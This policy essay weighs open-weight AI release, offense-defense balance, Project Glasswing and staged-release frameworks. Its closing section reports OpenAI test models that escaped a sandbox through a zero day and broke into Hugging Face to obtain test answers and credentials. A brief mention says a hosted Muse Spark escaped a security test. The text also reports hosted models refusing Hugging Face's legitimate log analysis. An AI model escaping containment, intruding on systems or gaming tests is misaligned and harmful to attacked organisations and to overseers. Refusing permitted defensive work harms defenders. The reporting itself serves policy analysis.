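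Amodei also has a commercial interest, since good open models limit what Anthropic can charge. Critics including David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused the company of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and says this was never his goal. His rejection of the ban is some evidence that he means it. But a crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators, and compulsory tests would burden a large company with its own safety researchers less than a newcomer. His arguments may still be correct, but his interest is a good reason for someone other than the big AI companies to write and run the tests.

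### Treating AI like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, compares advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. It proposes that society should spread a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and should not spread it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe.

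They put biology in the second group, along with attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and water plants. The companies that run these systems may leave known flaws unrepaired for years because the equipment can't stop for an update or the software's maker has gone out of business. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much easier to defend. Under their rule, a model that could only break into well-maintained browsers could be safe to publish, while one that could reliably shut down a water plant should stay private.

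Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government can deter another government by threatening something it values. They consider terrorists less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists are able to do. They cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made the nerve agent sarin despite limited expertise and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They fear what a similar group could do with an AI that supplied the missing expertise.

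They want states to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and get AI companies to detect and block malicious use. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would undo most of this, because a terrorist could download them instead of stealing them and remove the safeguards from his own copy. Only the chip controls would remain, and they work best against people who need a lot of chips. The comparison with uranium also fails here, since a state that gives away uranium has less of it, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights.

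The paper's "rogue actors" are terrorist groups and small pariah states, so the proposal leaves large states, and the companies they supervise, with the most dangerous AI. But the three authors also reject a single American project to monopolize superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. China could watch such a project by satellite and would probably sabotage it. The authors expect the great powers to hold one another back through threats of sabotage, and they call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If they are right, this might keep Washington and Beijing from dominating each other. It would do much less to protect the citizens of either country from their own government's use of AI.

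### Does cheap attack call for a single ruler?

An online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, makes the more radical argument that when attack is cheap enough, even a handful of powers holding the technology separately is too many. It reasons that if a weapon is cheap, devastating and nearly impossible to defend against, people can survive it only by stopping others from building it. Threats of retaliation work between a few states but break down as the number of owners grows. Training a given AI system also gets cheaper every year, so the longer the world waits, the more people will need policing. The essay concludes that a central authority must act early and be much stronger than everyone it restricts. It predicts that the American and Chinese governments will do this together, which would give their coalition a monopoly over the rest of the world.

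The author thinks people might live well under such rulers. AI could make goods so plentiful that a few generous rulers could support everyone while giving up little themselves. Selfish rulers could not easily push them aside, because the generous ones would also have terrible weapons. Similarly, the United States cannot simply impose its will on North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

A commenter on the essay thought this was the wrong lesson to draw from North Korea, whose bomb protects its government and leaves its people at that government's mercy. The commenter argued that many people want power over others, often more than they want to help them. In the commenter's view, ordinary people became politically important once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight, and they will keep their freedom only while they can harm the powerful. The commenter therefore welcomes cheap offensive weapons.

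The commenter makes a strong point that the monopolist is also a potential attacker. If almost no one can defend against an attack, the monopolist's subjects can't either, and they have no means of retaliation. Bostrom notes that if AI let rulers govern without their people's cooperation, they might even kill large numbers of them. But he adds that such rulers would have less reason to, since AI police would keep them in power anyway and they could easily afford to feed everyone. This makes mass killing seem less likely, but it is less reassuring about oppression.

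Arming everyone is a poor answer, though. A peasant could aim a musket at a knight, but an engineered disease would also kill the peasant's neighbors, so he could hardly use it to punish a ruler. If a million people had such a weapon, the calculation about a million users would apply to them.

The same calculation applies to rulers. A monopoly reduces N, the number of actors with access, to one. But p, the chance that an actor attacks in a given year, may be far higher for a ruler than one in a million, because rulers have often gained by turning on their subjects, while terrorists usually gain nothing. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a monopolist has a 1% chance of turning on its subjects each year. Over fifty years, the chance is about 40%. A million users with a p of one in a million would pose the same risk if defenses stopped 99% of their attacks.

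Cheap attacks are a good reason to keep the number of owners small and to enforce that limit, but they don't show that there should be only one. Suppose five states or institutions hold the dangerous capability, and each has the same 1% chance a year of abusing it. If nothing restrains them, abuse is about five times as likely as with a single owner. They become safer than a single owner only if watching and threatening one another cuts each one's chance of abuse by more than four-fifths. Rival powers might manage that for attacks on each other, but they have a poor record of protecting each other's citizens.

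Bostrom says that if the only goal were preventing catastrophe, one dominant superpower would in theory be enough. But he warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. For his surveillance system, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it, and the same design could apply to a dangerous hosted model. Each added party makes abuse harder but could also wrongly refuse a researcher with a good reason for wanting access.

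## Defenders first, delayed release, and waiting for a first disaster

Many people oppose both publishing a dangerous model immediately and keeping it private permanently. They expect the capability to spread eventually, so they focus on the period before it does. They disagree about who should have the model during that period, who should decide when it ends, and whether holding models back is worthwhile.

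### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, answered Hendrycks and colleagues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), soon after they proposed treating dangerous AI like uranium. She agrees that terrorists may get AI that could help them kill thousands or millions of people, but doubts that anyone can keep it from them indefinitely.

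Her reason is that training the best model costs more every year, while matching any given level of performance costs less. A government can limit how many companies build the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous data centers. Keeping everyone from having an AI able to help engineer smallpox gets harder every year, because the price of that ability keeps falling. An ability that requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only one good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking in the same way. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

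She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Much of the preparation she suggests doesn't need AI. It includes screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and helping power companies rework their security. People can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, which she supports for limited periods, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

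Toner's plan can work even if attack is currently cheaper than defense, provided that preparation changes this before the buffer runs out. If attack stays cheaper in a field however much people prepare, the buffer only postpones the harm. She admits that AI may advance too fast or that operators of critical infrastructure may be too slow. Someone might also find a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer even if no new model were released.

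### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to use such a buffer began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks joined at launch. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

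The model's first finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

The signatories of the industry's open letter wanted defenders to have models comparable to the attackers', while Glasswing's supporters want defenders to have better models than attackers have. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the good guy and the bad guy having the same model is already the bad scenario.

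By 22 May, according to Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were that serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers, and reported these figures for the most serious flaws:

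| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers (some unchecked) | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Across all severities, the share was lower, at about 6%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a count of 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 had been patched.

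Anthropic gives three reasons for the low numbers. It had reported many of the flaws only recently, and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. It probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost nothing had been patched. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But outsiders must then rely on the word of the company that sells the model for most of the totals.

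Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. So the shortage was mostly of people able to make repairs, and early access to a better bug-finder does little to relieve it.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that attackers can start exploiting a flaw as soon as its fix becomes public. IAPS cites a tracking site's estimate that the average time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. In a survey of 150 operators of industrial machinery, only 15% installed patches monthly or more often. For the rest, finding flaws faster might make things worse for a while.

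IAPS also noted that the first partners were mostly ordinary software companies. Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make the equipment that controls factories and power plants, did not appear to be among them. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including ones in power, water and health care, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. But new members cannot patch old machines whose makers no longer provide fixes.

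Glasswing makes sense if software becomes easier to defend than to attack once people fix its existing flaws. This is plausible because developers can use the same models to check new code before they release it. The approach fails where repairs take longer than the defenders' head start, and it would be much harder to copy in biology, where even a vaccine designed early takes a long time to reach people.

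### Choosing the defenders

Anthropic chose who got the head start, and most of the companies it named at the launch were already very powerful. In June the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, objected in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that restricting advanced models concentrates control in a few companies and US agencies. The center also thinks the restrictions take money and attention from repairing weak systems, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

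The arrangement can also hurt smaller security companies without Mythos, which may lose customers to CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks even if their own products are good. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports an argument that the arrangement could break the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade.

These objections are strongest against a permanent arrangement. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in its operating system, hundreds of millions of people benefit without access to the model. The Stimson Center itself accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. But the partners also learn to use a powerful general-purpose model before anyone else, and they can keep that advantage after the flaws are fixed.

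Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a program with three levels of access. Other security teams can apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. The government can also overrule Anthropic, as it did in June with the Fable order, when everyone, including defenders, lost access to Mythos 5.

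### Publishing later, or in stages

A release schedule would limit how long anyone could keep a head start. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposed an antitrust safe harbor for companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. American AI companies want this legal protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation without being sued as a cartel.

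Their main aim is to compete with China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The three think developers prefer Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. They admit that few models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and also safe to publish without putting the companies' trade secrets at risk.

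That range could disappear. If the best Chinese open model could already break into power plants, an American model good enough to replace it would probably fail an honest test of its capabilities. The evaluators could still approve it because criminals can already use the Chinese one, but they would then be measuring marginal risk, and the Chinese developer would in effect be setting the American safety standard. The proposal works best where attack is cheap only for the newest models and defenses soon catch up. For capabilities that stay hard to defend against, a fixed timetable would be dangerous unless failing the test actually blocked the release.

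*Position* (2025), a paper about small "analog" models, suggests a milder version in which the law would require each frontier company to publish a much smaller relative of its best model after a set delay. Researchers could study the smaller model and apply what they learn to the larger one. This would help safety research more than it would help anyone trying to match the most powerful AI.

Other proposals replace the timetable with conditions. Özcan and colleagues want decisions about openness to depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users, for approved uses in high-stakes fields.

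The most detailed plan comes from two Chinese organizations: Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes model weights. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish green models with ordinary precautions. They should release yellow models in stages or only to approved people, and suspend the release of red models.

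To place a model, developers consider where people will use it, who might misuse it and what it could do once an expert removed its safeguards. They then compare this danger with society's ability to withstand it. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year but acceptable in three years, after hospitals have improved their security. This comparison is more useful than asking whether a model is safe in itself, but it is hard to make for open weights because they reach every country at once. A country with modern hospitals may withstand a model that would do terrible damage elsewhere.

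Tse and colleagues say Z.ai used this approach for GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people used it through an API, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write this account, but it is some evidence that a Chinese company will voluntarily delay releasing a model's weights.

The American company Thinking Machines would add a stage in which customers adapt a model to their own needs while it stays on the company's machines. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company also explains how it decided to publish its Inkling models. It tested versions trained to comply with harmful requests and concluded that they added little risk beyond that of existing open models. The company admits that it has not yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should stop it.

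A serious weakness of comparing each model only with those already available is that small increases in danger add up. If each release may be 10% more dangerous than the last, ten releases can make the available models about 2.6 times as dangerous. Tse and colleagues warn about this and want developers to review the total increase periodically. But a developer that finds it too high can stop only its own next release.

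Staged release also gives people who fear concentrated power very little until the final stage, since the company can cut off their access at any earlier one. Nobody has to follow the stages, either. The voluntary testing program that the White House presented in August excludes open-weight models, according to Park's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects to this exclusion, noting that Meta plans to publish a newer version of Muse Spark and that an earlier, hosted version escaped a security test and altered another company's systems.

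### Making society harder to hurt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defended it a year later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that restriction makes society brittle. If safety depends mainly on keeping models from spreading, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could remove that protection everywhere at once, leaving people who relied on it with few other defenses.

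They also expect restrictions to grow. Because capabilities spread within months, a government serious about stopping this would have to control open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and investigated a programmer for releasing some, though encryption later made online banking possible.

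Their best example of resilience is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge amounts of odd input until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted them too, and software became safer. Defenders also had the advantage of better access to the systems they were testing.

The comparison with fuzzers is less reassuring about Mythos. A fuzzer mostly produces crashes, and someone with skill still has to turn a crash into a break-in. In *Claude Mythos #2*, thezvi reports Anthropic's figures from one test, in which Mythos Preview turned the flaws it found into working exploits 72.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so less than 1% of the time. If attackers get a model like that, many of them will no longer need the scarce skill of turning flaws into exploits.

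In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect the steps between reading instructions and releasing a disease. Attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous substances no matter where attackers get their information. This assumes that those steps stay difficult and that somebody guards them in every country that matters. Like Buterin's defensive technologies, the plan is meant to give defense an advantage it does not yet have.

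Resilience could fail because nobody does the work. It requires many agencies to spend money and cooperate for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the federal government as bad at that kind of policymaking. Schools and hospitals may also have no money to spare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access can help in the short run, and they think earlier testing could give defenders time. So they are closer to Toner than their title suggests, though they trust the buffer less than she does and rely more on what people build during it.

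### Waiting for the foreshock

Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that people worried about AI should not campaign against open weights yet, though he agrees that they could become dangerous and probably won't be sustainable in the long run. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them, as it did after 9/11 and COVID. He therefore thinks activists should spend their influence on preventing a disaster only when waiting for a smaller first one, a "foreshock", would be too late.

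Alexander believes a superintelligent AI would hide its plans until it could win, so people must prepare for that in advance. By contrast, he expects criminals with hacking tools to cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments to act, long before the internet could collapse. He also expects a warning from bioterrorism. Most non-state biological attacks on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He reasons that before AI makes an attack a thousand times more effective, it will make one twice as effective, so somebody's anthrax letters would kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything.

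He accepts that there might be no warning if attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. Suppose people attempt such attacks independently of one another, at an average rate of r a year, and AI takes T years to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance that nobody attempts one during those years is e^(−rT). With illustrative numbers, it comes to:

| | AI takes three years | AI takes one year |
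|---|---|---|
| One attempt every five years | 55% | 82% |
| One attempt every year | 5% | 37% |

Alexander thinks AI will also make attacks more frequent, which would move the world from the top row toward the bottom row. That helps a lot if progress takes three years, but if it takes one year, the chance of getting no warning is still more than a third.

An attempted attack warns people about AI only if they learn that AI was involved. A company that hosts a model may have a record of someone using it to plan an attack, but if he used an open model on his own computer, investigators might assume he had no help from AI. A contagious disease could also cause a catastrophe without smaller disasters first. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so an attacker with twice the skill may kill twice as many people, but attempts to start an epidemic could fail completely nine times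 and kill millions the tenth.

Alexander's better answer is that hacking alone will get people's attention. A ban that followed a wave of hacking would also stop the release of models that could help with biology. But hundreds of people get hacked every day, as he says, and it's not obvious how bad hacking would have to get before a government banned anything. The White House left open weights out of its August testing program only weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That break-in is a weak test of his theory, though, because the agents did not come from an open model and nobody died.

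A ban after the warning also cannot recall weights that people have already copied. In the slower example, where AI takes three years, the danger grows about eightfold each year. If terrorists needed a year to turn a newly published model into a first attack that killed two people, models published in the meantime would already make an attack about sixteen times as effective. If AI took one year, people would already have downloaded the thousandfold model when the ban arrived. A ban by one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish.

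Waiting is therefore safest where people can keep repairing the damage after the ban. That is roughly true of hacking, since companies can go on patching their software against the models already in circulation, but much less true of an engineered epidemic. For biology, a government could instead watch for attempts to misuse hosted models. If Alexander is right that the best open models trail the closed ones by about six months, these attempts could give some warning before an open model can be misused in the same way.

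His argument is also mainly advice to activists, who have little influence and need to save it. A minister who can already require tests doesn't have that reason to wait until somebody dies. People who want open weights because they fear concentrated power have reason to worry about a plan that ends in panic, since panic could lead to the emergency powers they fear.

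## Does spreading a capability help attackers or defenders more?

Everyone who argues about open weights makes some guess about whether attackers or defenders gain more when a capability spreads. Alexander's willingness to wait for a first disaster makes sense if people can repair the damage afterwards. In its open letter, the industry assumes that defenders can hold off attackers who have the same models. The theory behind such guesses mostly concerns armies and software flaws, but there is now some evidence on AI.

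### When both sides get stronger

In the street with one guard and one vandal, ten times the resources on both sides left the shopkeepers worse off. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked when growth has this effect and when it helps the defender instead. They start from a contest success function, an equation that gives the success an attacker can expect from what the two sides invest:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is whatever counts as success, such as land captured or computers broken into. They then increase A and D in a fixed ratio and see whether the attacker does better or worse.

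Whether attackers or defenders benefit more can change as spending grows. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains very little protection, because an invading army can walk around the end. Doubling the budget closes the gap and provides far more than twice the protection. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War but did not extend the line along Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defenders would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

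Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has N flaws that nobody has found yet. Attackers and defenders search for them separately, and A and D now stand for the number of flaws each side can expect to find. Attackers profit from zero days, which are flaws they know about and the defenders don't. The number they can expect is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defenders miss. (The "min" only stops either side from finding more flaws than there are.) If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the two sides mostly find different ones, and the attackers have 9 zero days. If each side finds 50, the attackers have 25. If each finds 90, the attackers have 9 again, and if each finds all 100, they have none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling,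 because growth favors offense first and defense later.

In this model, a tool that searches code ten times faster has the same effect as ten times the effort. Publishing the tool's weights would give both sides this increase at once. This would favor attackers if defenders have found only a small share of the flaws, and defenders if they have found most of them. Nobody knows which is true of most software, because nobody can count the remaining flaws.

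Attackers and defenders who use the same AI tools may find the same software flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap would help defenders. The best analysis they knew of suggested that people searching by hand rarely found the same flaws, so a defender who fixed one seldom deprived an attacker of it. A defender who runs the same model as the attacker on her code might fix exactly the flaws he would have used. This is a good argument for open models, and their supporters could emphasize it more, though an attacker may search longer or in different ways.

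The model is too kind to defenders in one respect, because it treats finding a flaw as fixing it. If defenders fix only 70% of the flaws they find (an illustrative figure), the benefit they get from better tools nearly disappears:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 33 |
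| 90 | 9 | 33 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 |

Even 70% looks optimistic for software that depends on volunteers, as the slow repairs under Project Glasswing suggest.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also identify two conditions for growth to favor defense in the end. Full protection of any point must stop an attack there, and the defender must eventually have the resources to fully protect every point. They doubt that missile defense can meet these conditions but think defense against swarms of small drones might. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

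### What publication gives each side

In 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, other researchers objected with arguments borrowed from computer security. They said that attackers would build such models anyway and that people need to study a threat to defend against it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show how easily an attacker could do the same. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) concluded that these arguments hold much better for software flaws than for most AI research.

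Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to set a rule for everyone, but a company predicting the harm from one release still has to consider what its competitors will do.

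Attackers also have to understand the knowledge and be able to use it. Those who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. An intelligence agency with its own experts may gain little, as may an unskilled person who can't follow the instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe note that published weights are especially useful to people who could not afford to train the model.

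Today's models probably also make capabilities available to less skilled people. Someone has to understand a scientific paper before he can use it, but he can ask a model to explain each step or write the code for him. This helps a small school's only computer technician as much as it helps a teenager who wants to break into the school's network.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew about the problem, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether a good fix exists, and how easily the fix can spread. Most of these factors favor defenders when the problem is a software flaw. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically.

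Spreading knowledge of a weakness helps defenders much less when the weakness is in locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Spreading knowledge of uranium enrichment helps defenders even less. If India and Pakistan had both received it in the 1960s, each could have destroyed the other's cities sooner, and neither could have used a centrifuge design to build better bunkers.

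Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to be hard to fix, like flaws in locks, because AI can imitate people. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which can't be patched like software. Software that detects fake voices might need to listen to everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector, which is a reason not to publish the detector.

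They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. They left out every other benefit of publication, including economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of AI companies. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power could accept their whole analysis and still want the weights published.

Their framework also predates models that can do a programmer's work. In 2020, a published model was mostly something for defenders to study. Such a model can now search a company's code for flaws and write the repairs, which partly makes up for defenders' shortage of skilled people, but someone still has to test and install each repair.

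### Software: better searching, slow repairs

The best recent evidence on how a strong model affects defenders is Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). It uses public records of software flaws to compare the 13 large American firms that had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get it.

The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, with about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and twice as many that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers, although attacks on a flaw can multiply enormously once it is public. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

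The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell by more than half because firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk's data therefore show that finding and publishing many more flaws did not help attackers in the first months, but not that attackers achieved less.

Outside researchers, who earn a bounty for each flaw they report in companies' software, did not have Mythos. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the 13 firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would predict something like this, because the firms had already found many of the flaws that outsiders would otherwise have discovered. But if honest researchers moved on to less protected code, criminals could do the same.

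Mosk studied a restricted release, which increased the defenders' ability but not the attackers', at least not through the same model. Publishing the weights would have increased both. He also could not see whether users installed the patches, which matters because organizations that neglect their defenses may soon face more attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites research on the ransomware gang Conti, which advertised for staff with considerable knowledge and training. This suggests that a shortage of skilled workers limited the gang's attacks, and a downloadable model could do some of the work such staff do.

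Experts have tended to expect attackers to gain first. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), by Potter and colleagues, analyzes who benefits from AI by comparing attackers and defenders and the economics of each side. Its polling suggests a growing consensus among experts that the balance may favor offense, at least in the short term, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had called the overall balance unclear and often contentious.

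Opinion is weak evidence, especially when the people giving it may mean different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that some writers judge the balance by how much each side spends, and others by how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. Attacks can become easier while the total damage falls.

Zhang gives a better reason to think attackers gain first. An attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to guard against every kind of attack, so attackers can tolerate more mistakes. A criminal can keep retrying with a model that fails 99 times out of 100, but the operator of a power station can't let that model rewrite its control software. Unreliable AI is therefore more useful for attack than for defense, and this advantage should shrink as models become more dependable.

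Speed may matter even more. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of a break-in depends heavily on how fast defenders detect an intruder compared with how fast he gets past their defenses. For example, an intruder might have to pass ten layers of security and beat an alarm at each one. If he and the alarm are equally fast, he beats it half the time, and about one attempt in a thousand gets through all ten layers. If the alarm is twice as fast, he beats it only a third of the time, and about one attempt in 59,000 succeeds. A defender who lost that speed advantage would need 16 layers to be as safe as before.

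It is hard to say which side AI will speed up more. Defenders have some control over this because they can require a person's approval for risky actions, slow down large transfers or lock an account after repeated failures. Human attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off an alarm.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 both sides of a serious intrusion used AI. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company had made the models less likely to refuse such work and confined them to a closed environment, from which they could only install software through an intermediary program.

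The models found a zero day in that program and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers, so they broke into its systems with a malicious dataset that made one of its machines run their code. They then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the models obtained three partial sets of answers to a different test.

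Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, staff first tried using hosted models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". The material contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which let them finish in hours instead of the usual days without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

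Supporters of open weights quickly cited the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Nvidia cited it when announcing an alliance to provide defenders with open models. The attack came from a closed laboratory, so keeping weights private did not prevent it. Forlini also cites reporting that OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, although a main advantage of hosting is supposed to be that developers can monitor their own models.

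The case suggests that Hugging Face's investigation would have taken longer without GLM-5.2. Help Net Security goes further and writes that effective defense would have been impossible without switching models. By Hugging Face's own account, though, its monitoring had already flagged the intrusion, and the refusals came later, during the analysis of the logs. A slower investigation can still be harmful, because it gives an attacker who holds working passwords more time to use them.

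The refusals may also be easier to fix than the dispute suggests. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program, which gives vetted security teams models with fewer restrictions, and Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. That advice makes sense even with trusted access, because a small company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night may not be approved until Monday. But a small company is also less likely than Hugging Face to own computers that can run a large open model.

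The defender's model also needed much less hacking skill to sort through logs than the attacking models needed to break in. The intrusion is therefore good evidence for publishing models like GLM-5.2, which helped an investigator work faster, but much weaker evidence for publishing a model as capable as OpenAI's prototype. With reduced refusals, the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol found an unknown flaw and broke into a real company without being told to. Anyone who downloaded a model that capable could remove its refusals too.

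The attack also shows why failed attempts do little to hinder an AI attacker. Most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed. A human attacker who made that many attempts would get tired and would probably be noticed. Hugging Face also detected and stopped the models, but only after they had got inside.

### Biology: quick attacks, slow countermeasures

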